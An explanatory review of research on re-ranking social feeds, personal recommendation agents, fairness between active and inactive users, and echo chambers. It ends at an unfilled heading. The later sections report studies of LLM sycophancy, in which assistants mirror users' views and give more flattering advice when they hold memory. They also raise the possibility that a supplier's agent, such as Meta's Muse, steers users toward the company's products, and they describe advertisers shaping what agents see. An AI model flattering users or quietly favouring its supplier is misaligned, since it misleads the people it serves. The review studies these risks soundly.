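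- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political or social issues with others that an LLM expected both an average Democrat and an average Republican to find worthwhile. The LLM rated each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and a post needed at least 3 from both.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, chosen to match topics the user had already seen. A quarter of the selection came from left-leaning sources, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the middle. These posts could make up no more than 15% of what a user saw in a day.

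Each algorithm had between 1,300 and 1,450 users, and about 2,700 people in the control group kept the platforms' usual ranking.

### What changed over the following months?

Stray's team measured polarization with an index that combined warmth towards each party with how comfortable people felt about having friends in each. Across all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The table shows this result and the estimates for each algorithm. The experience column combines answers about whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level.

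| Algorithm | Polarization (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) | Time on Facebook | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 | +0.01 |
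| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* | −0.37* | −0.20* |

A change of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. Most of the estimates in Nyhan's Facebook experiment were also within 0.03 of zero, though none was significant. The likely effect sizes in the two studies therefore differ less than the labels "significant" and "null" suggest.

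The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. On its own, this change was significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues call it similar to the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but Piccardi's figure covers only warmth towards the other party. In the longer trial, people seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant separately. Part of the reduction may therefore come from disappointment with their own party.

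Two algorithms significantly reduced polarization by themselves: *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*. The second reduced it more than *Uprank Bridging* alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that demoting hostile posts matters as well as promoting constructive ones.

Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't change significantly. Knowledge of the news didn't either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Participants had to tell real headlines from altered ones, five at a time, so the test may have missed other things they learned.

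*Add News* had the largest effect on polarization and worsened people's experience the most. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news may have upset people, and that the competition algorithms may have replaced posts they valued. The second explanation can't apply to *Add News*, which removed nothing. *Diverse Approval* did replace posts, yet it had little effect on experience. The harm to people's experience seems to depend on what an algorithm adds, though the experiment doesn't show which posts people disliked.

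Changes in time spent were small in absolute terms. The reported increase on X was 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) a day, roughly a tenth of the three minutes or so that participants averaged there. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could become less divisive without losing engagement.

This is plausible for X, but the figures may not describe all five algorithms. The study's supplementary tables give nearly the same changes for the two bridging algorithms alone, and the simple average of the five separate estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes. *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute, so the effect on engagement depends on the algorithm.

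### Who kept the extension?

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. These people made up the final sample. The follow-up surveys received 5,700 responses just before the November election and 3,739 in January, about 40% of the final sample.

People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison between the groups is probably fair. Results also stayed almost the same whether the researchers included everyone who kept the extension for two days or only those who kept it for two weeks. But everyone studied was willing to leave a research tool in their browser, and other people may react differently.

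Many participants removed the extension almost immediately. Stray and colleagues think some of them misunderstood when they would be paid, since the $5 payments were for surveys taken weeks or months later. Early dropout is therefore a poor guide to how many people would abandon a tool they had chosen themselves. Recruitment was also difficult. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and the project spent over $400,000 on recruitment.

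The evidence is also weaker for Facebook and Reddit than for X. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the experiment, polarization fell by an estimated 0.015 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. This group was smaller, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of re-ranking on Facebook and Reddit, but the experiment provides little direct evidence of one.

### Would platforms get larger effects?

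Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if platforms adopt such algorithms, because a platform could change everything participants saw. Their extension worked only on computers, whereas people do most of their social media browsing on phones. Participants spent an average of about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and less than two on Reddit through the browser.

They also argue that the effects of changing everyone's feed would spread through the network. If people become less hostile, they may share fewer hostile posts, so their friends would see fewer too. Politicians, journalists and others who post for an audience might also adapt. For example, a politician who gets more attention for personal stories than for insults has a reason to tell more stories.

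These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test them. Some people might also learn to write posts that score well for compassion but are just as divisive. Only the argument about phones applies much to someone who uses an agent alone, because one person's agent can't give politicians a reason to change and won't change what that person's friends share.

The trial also doesn't show what six months of re-ranking would do. The two bridging algorithms started on 6 September, but the others started in early October and didn't reach Facebook until 21 October. By the final survey in mid-January, participants had used re-ranked feeds for about three to four and a half months. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so they believe they measured a lasting effect. But the extension was still running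 during the final survey, so the study can't show whether people's feelings would have returned to normal without it.

### Letting people choose the values

In both trials, the researchers decided what to promote. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets users decide. They choose which of 78 values they want to see more or less of on X, and an LLM rates each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present in each post. The extension then re-ranks the feed as it loads.

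The researchers started with 145 values from six existing frameworks, including Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a list of what Reddit communities care about. They removed values that an LLM couldn't judge from a single post and merged those that usually appeared together. In a check covering 12 values, the LLM was right 81% of the time about whether a value was present. Its ratings were also closer to the average human rating than one person's typically were.

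Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used the extension and ran an experiment with 257 others. The interviewees liked having control and became more aware of the values in their existing feeds. In the experiment, people with access to the full library could specify what they wanted more precisely than people who could choose values from only one framework.

One value left out of the library was "Diversity of Content", because nobody can judge it from a single post. So Alexandria, like the interview system on Bluesky, can't handle Ana's request for politics from more than one side.

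Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a smaller set of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tolerance, tradition, wealth and power. An LLM scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and each value has a weight between −1 and 1. The post's total is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where w is the weight and v the post's score on that value. Suppose Ana sets tolerance to 1, power to −0.5 and everything else to zero. A post that scores 4 for tolerance and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. One that scores 0 for tolerance and 5 for power gets −2.5, so it appears further down.

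To test whether people could see the difference, the researchers gave 141 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed each person pairs of feeds made from posts in their own X feed. One feed kept X's order, and the other promoted a value the person had rated highly. People identified the value-based feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Everyone recognised feeds that promoted preserving nature, but people did no better than chance with feeds that promoted avoiding upsetting others.

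In a second experiment, 250 people could use sliders to set the weight of each value. The more values they combined, the harder it became to recognise the result, although this effect eventually levelled off. Simple controls may therefore be easier to use than a complete description of someone's values.

The order of posts in the new feeds was very different from X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two orders for 188 feeds using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06, which means that X's ranking and the ranking based on the user's values put a given pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

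As with any re-ranking, though, the sliders could only reorder posts that X had already selected. They are also for values rather than political positions. Ana might get more conservative posts by promoting tradition and more liberal ones by promoting equality, but this is indirect, and nothing would keep the two in balance.

### Can simulated users predict the results?

Trials like Stray's are expensive, so researchers would like to test ideas on simulated users first. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tried this with 13,835 LLM agents, each with an age, a gender and a level of education. They aimed to increase engagement with reliable news. At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real posts from X and could like, repost or comment on them, or follow their authors.

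| Change to each feed of 40 posts | News as a share of agents' actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added, under celebrities' names | 15.0% |
| Two news posts added, at or near the top | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues checked the simulation against a 2024 experiment in which Yu and colleagues steered YouTube's algorithm towards news. The share of news rose by 12.0 percentage points in people's recommendations and by 16.3 points in their viewing, or 1.36 points of viewing for each point of exposure. The simulation produced 1.33 points of engagement for each point of exposure when it added two news posts, and 1.11 when it added four.

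The match is encouraging, but it is between watching videos on one platform and liking and sharing posts on another, and it covers only the addition of news. There is no human study to check the most striking result, the effect of moving news to the top, and that result may partly reflect how LLMs read. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of the agents' actions involved the first three posts, whatever those posts were about. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, as Paper Skygest's users did, but they scroll through it, whereas the agents received all 40 posts as one block of text.

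The simulation measured engagement with news rather than feelings about political opponents, so it doesn't reproduce the results of either large trial. It also couldn't have revealed some of the problems that arose with real people. *Add News* worsened participants' experience, and many removed the extension. Li's agents couldn't leave, and the researchers excluded the roughly 1,200 that never did anything. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, which seems reasonable.

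### What carries over to a personal agent?

A browser extension can re-rank a closed platform's feed within a few seconds, without the company's help, and an LLM can judge posts well enough to change the feed in the intended way. Someone who wanted less hostility in their feed could ask an agent to do what Piccardi's extension did, using only the posts the platform had already sent. An agent that copied *Add News* would also need a supply of posts from news outlets.

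The effects on attitudes may not carry over as easily to agents that people choose for themselves. Participants in the two large trials agreed to let researchers change their feeds, but they didn't choose the goal. A person who asks an agent for calmer politics knows what the agent is doing and may be more patient with a feed that is sometimes dull. That person may also be less hostile to begin with, which would leave less to improve. Some of Bonsai's users asked for less outrage, so there is some demand, but nobody has measured whether the resulting feed changed how they felt about the other party.

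A feed can also become less hostile without becoming broader. An agent that demotes hostile posts will demote some from the other side, including some with arguments its user would otherwise have seen. *Diverse Approval* favoured posts that both parties would find worthwhile, so it could leave out a strong argument for one side if only that side wanted to read it. *Add News* came closest to broadening people's feeds, because it drew on outlets from across the political spectrum. But it matched articles to each user's history without trying to preserve that balance, so some users may have received news mostly from their own side. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw, and could use these records to check whether any of the five algorithms increased the share of items from the other side.

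## Whom do user-side agents help, and whom do they harm?

An agent can improve recommendations on average and still make them worse for many people. A common claim is that agents help less-active users most. The reasoning is that a shared model learns mainly from heavy users, whose habits can outweigh everyone else's, while a personal agent learns from one person.

### Do shared models favour active users?

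*User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested four recommenders on Amazon data for beauty products, groceries and health products. It split users into the 5% with the most recorded interactions and everyone else. For all four recommenders and in all three categories, NDCG@10 was 18 to 32 percentage points higher for the active 5%. On groceries, the NeuMF recommender scored 68.3% for active users and 36.1% for the rest.

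Li and colleagues then re-ranked everyone's lists to shrink the gap. Their software chose the items with the highest total predicted appeal, subject to the condition

|average quality for active users − average quality for the rest| ≤ ε

where a smaller ε is stricter. NeuMF's gap on groceries fell from 32.2 points to 10.9, mostly because active users got worse recommendations. Their score dropped by 18.3 points, while everyone else's rose by 3.0. The overall average still went up slightly, from 38.9% to 40.1%, because less active users are the large majority.

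In *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rahmani and Dehghan (2022) point out that this method assumes the software knows which items people really chose, which a working platform doesn't know in advance. They repeated the test on eight datasets without this information and found that the method's success depended heavily on the type of item and on who counted as disadvantaged. The size of the original gap also depends on how people are grouped. When Li and colleagues grouped people by the most expensive item they had bought, NeuMF's gap on groceries was 13 points instead of 32.

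The way engineers tune a model can widen the gap between active and inactive users. Many recommenders learn by comparing each item a person chose with one or more items they didn't choose. *Evaluating and Addressing Fairness Across User Groups in Negative Sampling* (2023) reports that using more than one unchosen item always improved recommendations for the most active of four user groups, which did best with 16. It sometimes made recommendations worse for inactive users. An engineer who picks the setting with the best average result could therefore harm inactive users.

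### Do less-active users gain more from an agent?

In *InstructAgent*, another version of the iAgent paper, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue that their agent protects less-active users because it builds each person's profile from that person's feedback alone. They count the top 20% of users as active and the rest as less active. If this explanation is right, less-active users should gain more from the agent than active users.

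The table compares the HR@1 (in percent) of i²Agent, the version with a profile, with that of the best competing method the paper reports for each group.

| Dataset | Less-active: best rival | Less-active: i²Agent | Active: best rival | Active: i²Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 32.93 | 37.92 (+5.0) | 28.71 | 33.27 (+4.6) |
| Amazon films | 35.17 | 47.32 (+12.2) | 35.47 | 44.71 (+9.2) |
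| Goodreads | 22.91 | 32.67 (+9.8) | 19.82 | 29.76 (+9.9) |
| Yelp | 32.83 | 39.02 (+6.2) | 30.17 | 43.25 (+13.1) |

The agent helped both groups, but it gave no consistent advantage to less-active users, the people it was meant to protect. On Amazon books, the score rose by 15% in relative terms for less-active users and 16% for active ones. The gains on Goodreads were also about equal. Less-active users gained more on films, but active users gained twice as much as less-active ones on Yelp.

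Xu and colleagues attribute the protection to the profile, so a more direct test is to add the profile to the basic iAgent. Doing so raised HR@1 by 1 to 8 points for less-active users and by 3 to 10 points for active ones.

These figures don't fully test the claim, because the comparison by activity leaves out SASRec and the other recommenders that learn only from users' behaviour, which are the models that active users are supposed to dominate. The best competing model on three of the datasets was EasyRec, which matches items to the request instead.

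On books, active users got worse results than less-active ones, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the active users' long histories, because LLMs tend to do worse with longer texts. EasyRec's results make that explanation doubtful, because EasyRec didn't use the histories in this test and still did worse for active users. Perhaps active users had chosen books that were harder to identify from a request.

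Small differences in the table may mean little. On films, EasyRec's overall score of 34.96% is lower than its score for either activity group, even though an overall average must lie between the averages of the two groups that make it up. The figures by activity may come from separate runs or from only some of the users.

The dataset also contains few people with very short histories. The researchers say in one place that they removed users with fewer than five recorded actions, and in another that they used a "10-core" filter, which normally means a minimum of ten. The average number of recorded choices per user ranged from 14 for films to 53 for Goodreads. In the Amazon data that Li and colleagues used, only 15% to 21% of users had ten or more interactions in the part used for training, so a minimum of ten would have excluded most of the people they were worried about.

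### When an agent overrides a good ranking

An agent can do harm only if the ranking it changes is already good, so MediateRec, the benchmark that Xia and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a strong platform ranking of 50 items. The agent sees this ranking and the user's history on the platform and on other services, then picks a final top ten.

If the platform's top ten lacked the item the person went on to choose and the agent's top ten includes it, that is a rescue. If the platform's top ten had the item and the agent dropped it, that is a harmful override. The agent's hit rate is therefore

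agent's HR@10 = platform's HR@10 + rescues − harmful overrides

with everything expressed as a percentage of users. For films, the platform's hit rate was 56.0%. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, rescued the right film for 4.1% of users and dropped it for 9.9%, so its hit rate was 56.0 + 4.1 − 9.9, or about 50%. Out of 1,000 people, the agent would help 41 and harm 99.

Xia and colleagues treated Amazon's product categories as if they were separate platforms, so when the agent recommended films, a person's book purchases counted as history from another platform. They also used real data on 645 people who played games on Steam and on Nintendo or Xbox consoles, and had the agent revise a ranking of Steam games.

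| Agent | Films: rescues | Films: harmful overrides | Films: HR@10 | Games: rescues | Games: harmful overrides | Games: HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 56.0 | n/a | n/a | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 4.1 | 9.9 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 56.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 40.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 63.2 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 10.3 | 4.0 | 62.2 | 13.2 | 6.0 | 47.9 |

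Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, beat the platform on all five datasets, but it still made recommendations worse for some users. On the games dataset, it dropped the right item for 9.0% of users. The platform had found the right item for only 40.8% of users, so Opus lost more than a fifth of the platform's good recommendations, despite instructions that keeping the platform's order was often the right decision.

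With Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, about one game player in eight gained the right game and an equal number lost it. Haiku's average was therefore identical to the platform's, at 40.8%, and doesn't reveal these changes.

The trained version of Qwen3-4B did about as well as Opus on films and better on games, where it rescued the right item for about 85 of the 645 people and dropped it for about 39. Its advantage was clearest in the top three places, which included the right game for 26.2% of people, compared with 21.1% for Opus and 20.5% for the platform.

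### Teaching an agent when to intervene

Xia and colleagues first trained the small model on 2,000 answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then had it write eight answers for each user and rewarded those that placed the right item near the top. On games, the model scored 39.7% after the first stage, slightly worse than the platform, and 47.4% after training with ordinary rewards.

A reward of this kind can't distinguish an agent that used its knowledge of the person from one that shuffled the list and got lucky. The researchers' own method, PAMO, therefore measures how much each answer relied on the person's history elsewhere. The software hides that history and calculates how likely the model would then have been to write the same reasons:

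support = (1/n) × log [P(reasons, given the full history) / P(reasons, given the platform's history only)]

where n is the length of the reasons in tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. If the history made no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the support is zero. Among answers that rescue an item, those with more support get a larger share of the reward. Among answers that drop one, those with more support get a larger share of the penalty. Another rule stops the method from favouring well-supported answers that improve the list only slightly. Without that rule, the method did worse than ordinary rewards.

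PAMO raised the hit rate on games by only half a point more than ordinary rewards did, a difference of about three people, although the gain in the top three was four points. Most of the improvement in the hit rate therefore came from standard training.

In one published success, the agent moved a concert film by Robert Plant, Led Zeppelin's singer, from 37th in the platform's ranking to first. The person's film purchases included *Dead Poets Society* and *American Sniper*, and their music purchases included two Led Zeppelin albums. In another case, the only history from elsewhere was a blender, a golf putting mat and a comic, so the agent left a Zelda figure at the top of a list of toys.

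Xia and colleagues measured accuracy rather than breadth. The Robert Plant film was new to this person's list but matched a taste they already had. A person who asks for variety might also want the agent to drop a film they would otherwise have chosen, and the benchmark would count that as harm.

### A different reason less-active users might gain

Less-active users could also benefit more if the platform serves them less well, because an agent then has more missed items to rescue and fewer good recommendations to drop by mistake. Users whom the platform already serves well have less to gain and more to lose.

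Suppose an agent recovers 20% of the good items the platform missed and drops 10% of those the platform found. For active users, the platform's hit rate is 70%. The agent adds 20% of the remaining 30, or 6 points, and removes 7, so their hit rate falls by 1 point. For less-active users, the platform's hit rate is 35%. The agent adds 13 points and removes 3.5, a net gain of 9.5.

The example assumes that the agent judges both groups equally well. If someone has bought only two things in their life, the agent may have too little data to recover 20% of what the platform missed. But a person can be new to one service and have a long history with others. People in the Amazon tests had made an average of only 3 to 5 earlier purchases in the category concerned, but those in the grocery and beauty tests had made about 32 and 27 elsewhere. Such people may gain the most from an agent that can use their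 whole history, while a person with no history anywhere would have to rely on describing what they want.

MediateRec could test this, because Xia and colleagues kept people with short histories, requiring only one earlier record on the platform and one elsewhere. But they report results only for all users together. Comparing the datasets doesn't reveal a pattern either. The trained model gained 7.1 points both on toys, where people averaged 2.8 earlier purchases, and on Steam, where they averaged 11.9 games played.

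Agents also affect the people who make and sell things, since moving one seller's product up moves another's down. Rahmani and Dehghan warn that a fairness method designed only for users can change how visible sellers are. Neither Xu's nor Xia's team measured this.

### Who benefits from a calmer political feed?

It is also unclear which users benefited from the browser extension that re-ranked Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray and colleagues estimated its effects separately by race, gender and party, but the overall reduction in polarization was so small that a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect any but large differences between groups.

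The most relevant comparison is between people who saw a lot of political or toxic content before the experiment and people who saw little, because a re-ranker has little to fix in a feed that is mostly about gardening. Stray and colleagues planned this comparison but have left it for a later paper.

### Who would use one?

The trial offers some evidence on who would accept such a tool, although participants were joining a paid study rather than choosing an agent for themselves. Only 3.7% of the people who completed the screening survey ended up in the final sample. Many of the others were ineligible because participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, which excluded people who use only a phone. Of those who installed the extension, 5,294 (just under a third) still had it in January. The final sample was relatively well educated (43% had a college degree),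 and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

An agent that follows written requests works best for people who can describe what they want. The LLM-written requests in Xu's tests averaged about 40 tokens (roughly 30 words) on three of the datasets and 164 tokens on books. Many real users would type three or four words, and some would struggle to explain their taste at any length. An interview like the one tested on X users might help some of them.

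Cost also affects who benefits. Xu and colleagues report that Google charged $5 for every 1,000 searches through the service their agent used. An agent that searched ten times a day would cost about $18 a year for searches alone, before the cost of the LLM. Someone who chose a cheap model might get worse recommendations than the platform's, as happened with the untrained Qwen3-4B. The trained version suggests that a small model needn't be bad, but few people could train one themselves, so the quality of cheap agents would depend on companies or volunteers doing it.

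A person also has to want variety. People who are bored with their feed may ask for something different, as one Bonsai user did, but those who enjoy a one-sided feed have no reason to ask, and those who have learned to distrust the other side may tell the agent to keep it out. The people with the narrowest political feeds could therefore be the least likely to request a broader one. This is plausible, but no one seems to have measured it.

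If the guess is right, comparing people who use an agent with people who don't would make the agent look more effective than it is. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 have feeds that are 80% like-minded and 800 have feeds that are 45% like-minded. An agent reduces this share to 40% for anyone who uses it, but only 4 people from the first group and 120 from the second do, so 196 of the 200 people with narrow feeds still have them. The users' feeds are then 40% like-minded and the non-users' feeds average 53%, a difference of 13 points. The agent caused only 6 of those points, because its users' feeds already averaged 46% before they started using it.

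A company could reach more of these people by making variety the agent's default. But the company would then decide what counts as variety, rather than the user, and people who disliked the result could switch it off.

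## Could a personal agent build an echo chamber of its own?

If Ben tells his agent to hide every post from the other party, the agent could do this more thoroughly than a platform would. Engagement-driven ranking can let opposing posts through if people react to them, as the results from Facebook and X suggest. An agent that follows Ben's instruction would hide those posts regardless of how people react. If it also reads his news sites and runs his searches, it applies the same filter to all of them.

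Lazar and colleagues think people exaggerate this objection. They point out that people can already stay in a narrow bubble if they want to, and most don't. This fits the Facebook data, in which few users had an almost entirely like-minded feed. But keeping every opposing voice out of several apps takes some effort, and an agent could reduce that effort to writing a single sentence. People may also narrow their view without meaning to.

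### One-sided questions

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) argues that people can filter information by how they word a prompt, possibly without realising it. For example, someone who asks about the benefits of a policy will mostly hear about its benefits.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma et al., 2024) reports an early test of this, in which 115 people researched universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a conventional search engine that listed articles, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4 that summarised them. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic.

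The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries in which they sought support for their existing view and subtracted the percentage in which they sought the opposite. Someone who made three supportive queries and two opposing ones would score 20%. The average was 1.5% with the search engine and 15.0% with the chatbot. Adding links to the sources made no difference.

The chatbot didn't change people's stated attitudes or make the essays they wrote afterwards more one-sided, probably because it gave balanced answers even to biased questions. But when shown two new articles, chatbot users agreed with the one on their own side about 1.8 points more than with the opposing one on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for people who had used the search engine.

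Sharma and colleagues then recruited more people to use chatbots designed to take a side, and compared these participants with those who had used the neutral chatbot.

| Chatbot | Excess of supportive queries | Attitude shift towards own side (six-point scale) | Excess of supportive sentences in essay | Gap in agreement between the two articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 42.9% | 0.27 | 51.7% | 2.44 |
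| Neutral | 15.6% | 0.00 | 34.8% | 1.84 |
| Disagrees with the user | 12.3% | 0.08 | 15.6% | 1.51 |

The agreeable chatbot nearly tripled the excess of supportive queries. The chatbot that disagreed had little effect on what people asked or believed, although their essays were somewhat less one-sided. People didn't rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, so someone with an agent like this might see no reason to correct it. The sessions were short and covered a single topic, and the effect on attitudes was only marginally significant.

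An agent that searches by itself can make the same mistake as its user. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers suggested a wrong answer to an agent, then let it search a balanced set of sources. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, mostly because agents gave the wrong answer instead of hedging. The GPT-5.6 models tended to miss the opposing evidence. Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it. Three other models opened it and still gave wrong answers, so an agent can read both sides and still give its user an unbalanced answer.

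Correct user suggestions generally improved accuracy, so the agents may have been treating the user as a reliable source, which is often sensible. The questions also had right answers, unlike most policy disputes.

### Agreement and memory

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to flatter its user or agree with them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports tests of 13 assistants with simulated users who held different views. The median sycophancy rate was 50% when the user asked directly for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the two debated the subject. Most of the assistants that seemed to have firm opinions mirrored the user's views after sustained argument.

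Ben may not even have to state an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model told only that someone belongs to a group may guess their views from a stereotype and shift towards those views. A personal agent remembers its user, so it can base its guesses on much more information than one label.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how memory affects an LLM's advice, using two weeks of real conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot. They asked five LLMs for advice on personal disputes, with and without information about each student, and measured how often the advice avoided saying that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a short memory profile of the student increased how often this happened by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16%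 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, so the problem doesn't seem inevitable.

Some of the increase may have come from giving the models more text. Conversations unrelated to the student raised the measure by 9% for Gemini and 15% for Llama.

Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. When a model correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations scored 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini made a reasonably accurate guess for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

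Memory may matter less for questions of fact. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found no systematic increase in agreement with users' mistaken beliefs when models had personal information. On one set of questions, eight of nine models showed no significant change. But personalization did make models more emotionally validating in open-ended conversations. Choosing someone's news is a matter of judgement, so the results on personal advice are probably the better guide to what an agent would do.

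Flattery can also affect people. Rathje and colleagues (2025), cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), reported that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more overconfident. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) covers two preregistered studies with 1,604 people, but they concerned personal conflicts rather than politics.

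*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes an extreme case in which Cheng gave an LLM detailed personal notes to help with self-reflection, and within 48 hours was handing decisions over to it. When Cheng asked an acquaintance for "external input that does not come from an AI", the acquaintance sent some criticisms, and Cheng had the LLM write the reply. The evidence is Cheng's own account, and one of the two people who noticed the change later became a co-author. Cheng also has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which the paper acknowledges as a possible explanation. A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether it would happen to anyone else.

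The paper points out that telling an LLM to ignore personal notes doesn't remove them from the text it is processing, so they can still influence its answers. Cheng's next version kept the notes out of conversations that didn't need them, and the paper reports no similar problem with it.

### What happens when people control the filter?

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2021 experiment with a political news recommender that didn't use an LLM. The recommender learned from people's votes for and against articles, each of which had a political score from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). All 102 participants voted on 30 articles. Half could also see what the system had inferred about them and use sliders to change the topics and average political position of the articles it recommended.

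Political variety, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.16 for people without the sliders and 0.17 for people with them, so on average the sliders made little difference to the narrowing.

The sliders did affect how partisan the articles were. Among people whose recommendations were the most extreme at the start, the recommendations moved 0.40 points closer to the centre for those with sliders and barely moved for those without. Among people whose recommendations were the least extreme at the start, they moved 0.15 points away from the centre for those with sliders and 0.12 points towards it for those without. Each of these groups had only about 17 people, and the differences wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

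Moderate news can also be narrow. A list of articles that all score 0 has the same average as a list split evenly between −2 and 2, but its entropy is zero, compared with 0.43 for the split list. Many participants moved from one extreme to the centre and ended up with less variety. An agent asked for "balanced news" could also reduce variety by showing only centrist articles.

### A few models choosing for millions of people

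Even if every agent serves its own user well, the agents' choices could become too similar. If millions of people use agents built on a few models, any popularity bias in those models affects all of those people at once.

Suppose a good but little-known book has a 5% chance of being noticed by any one critic. With 20 critics working independently, the chance that at least one of them recommends it is

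1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If two models replace the critics, the chance is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. This calculation overstates the danger, because one model can recommend different books to people with different requests and histories. But if a model has no information about a book, it is unlikely to recommend that book to any of them.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (infoDOCKET, 2025) compared four AI search systems with Google's ordinary results on more than 4,600 queries. The AI systems drew on a wider range of sources and often cited less-known websites. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to 11,000 real queries and found significant biases in which sources AI systems cited. These findings are compatible, since a system can cite many different sites and still favour certain kinds. Neither study compared what agents choose for large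 numbers of different users, so they don't show whether those users would become more alike.

### Whom does the agent work for?

An agent may also favour the company that supplies it. Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that people message it in its own app or on WhatsApp, and that it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for them. It also remembers preferences, makes unprompted suggestions and can turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list.

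Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that the company keeps people's conversations away from its advertising systems. Meta plans to release a version whose contents the company can't see, but until then this promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*).

Even that version would protect only the conversations. Meta would still control how the agent behaves. Because Meta earns money when people spend time on Facebook and Instagram, it has a reason to make Muse suggest an Instagram video instead of an equally good article elsewhere. Neither Constantin nor Ortutay reports that Muse does this. If it did, users would find it hard to detect, because each suggestion could be reasonable on its own.

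Outside companies may also try to influence agents. According to Yuan and colleagues, Bergemann and colleagues (2026) show that advertisers and providers may strategically shape the evidence an assistant sees, its rankings and its interactions with users. For example, a hotel might rewrite its description to suit agents or pay for a higher ranking.

An agent's supplier that took commissions from some sources could set the penalty for those sources in Yuan's formula close to zero. Yuan and colleagues therefore want users to be able to see which sources the agent consulted and to change its rules. They warn that an agent can sound as if the user controls it while someone else decides which options it can choose from.

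### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

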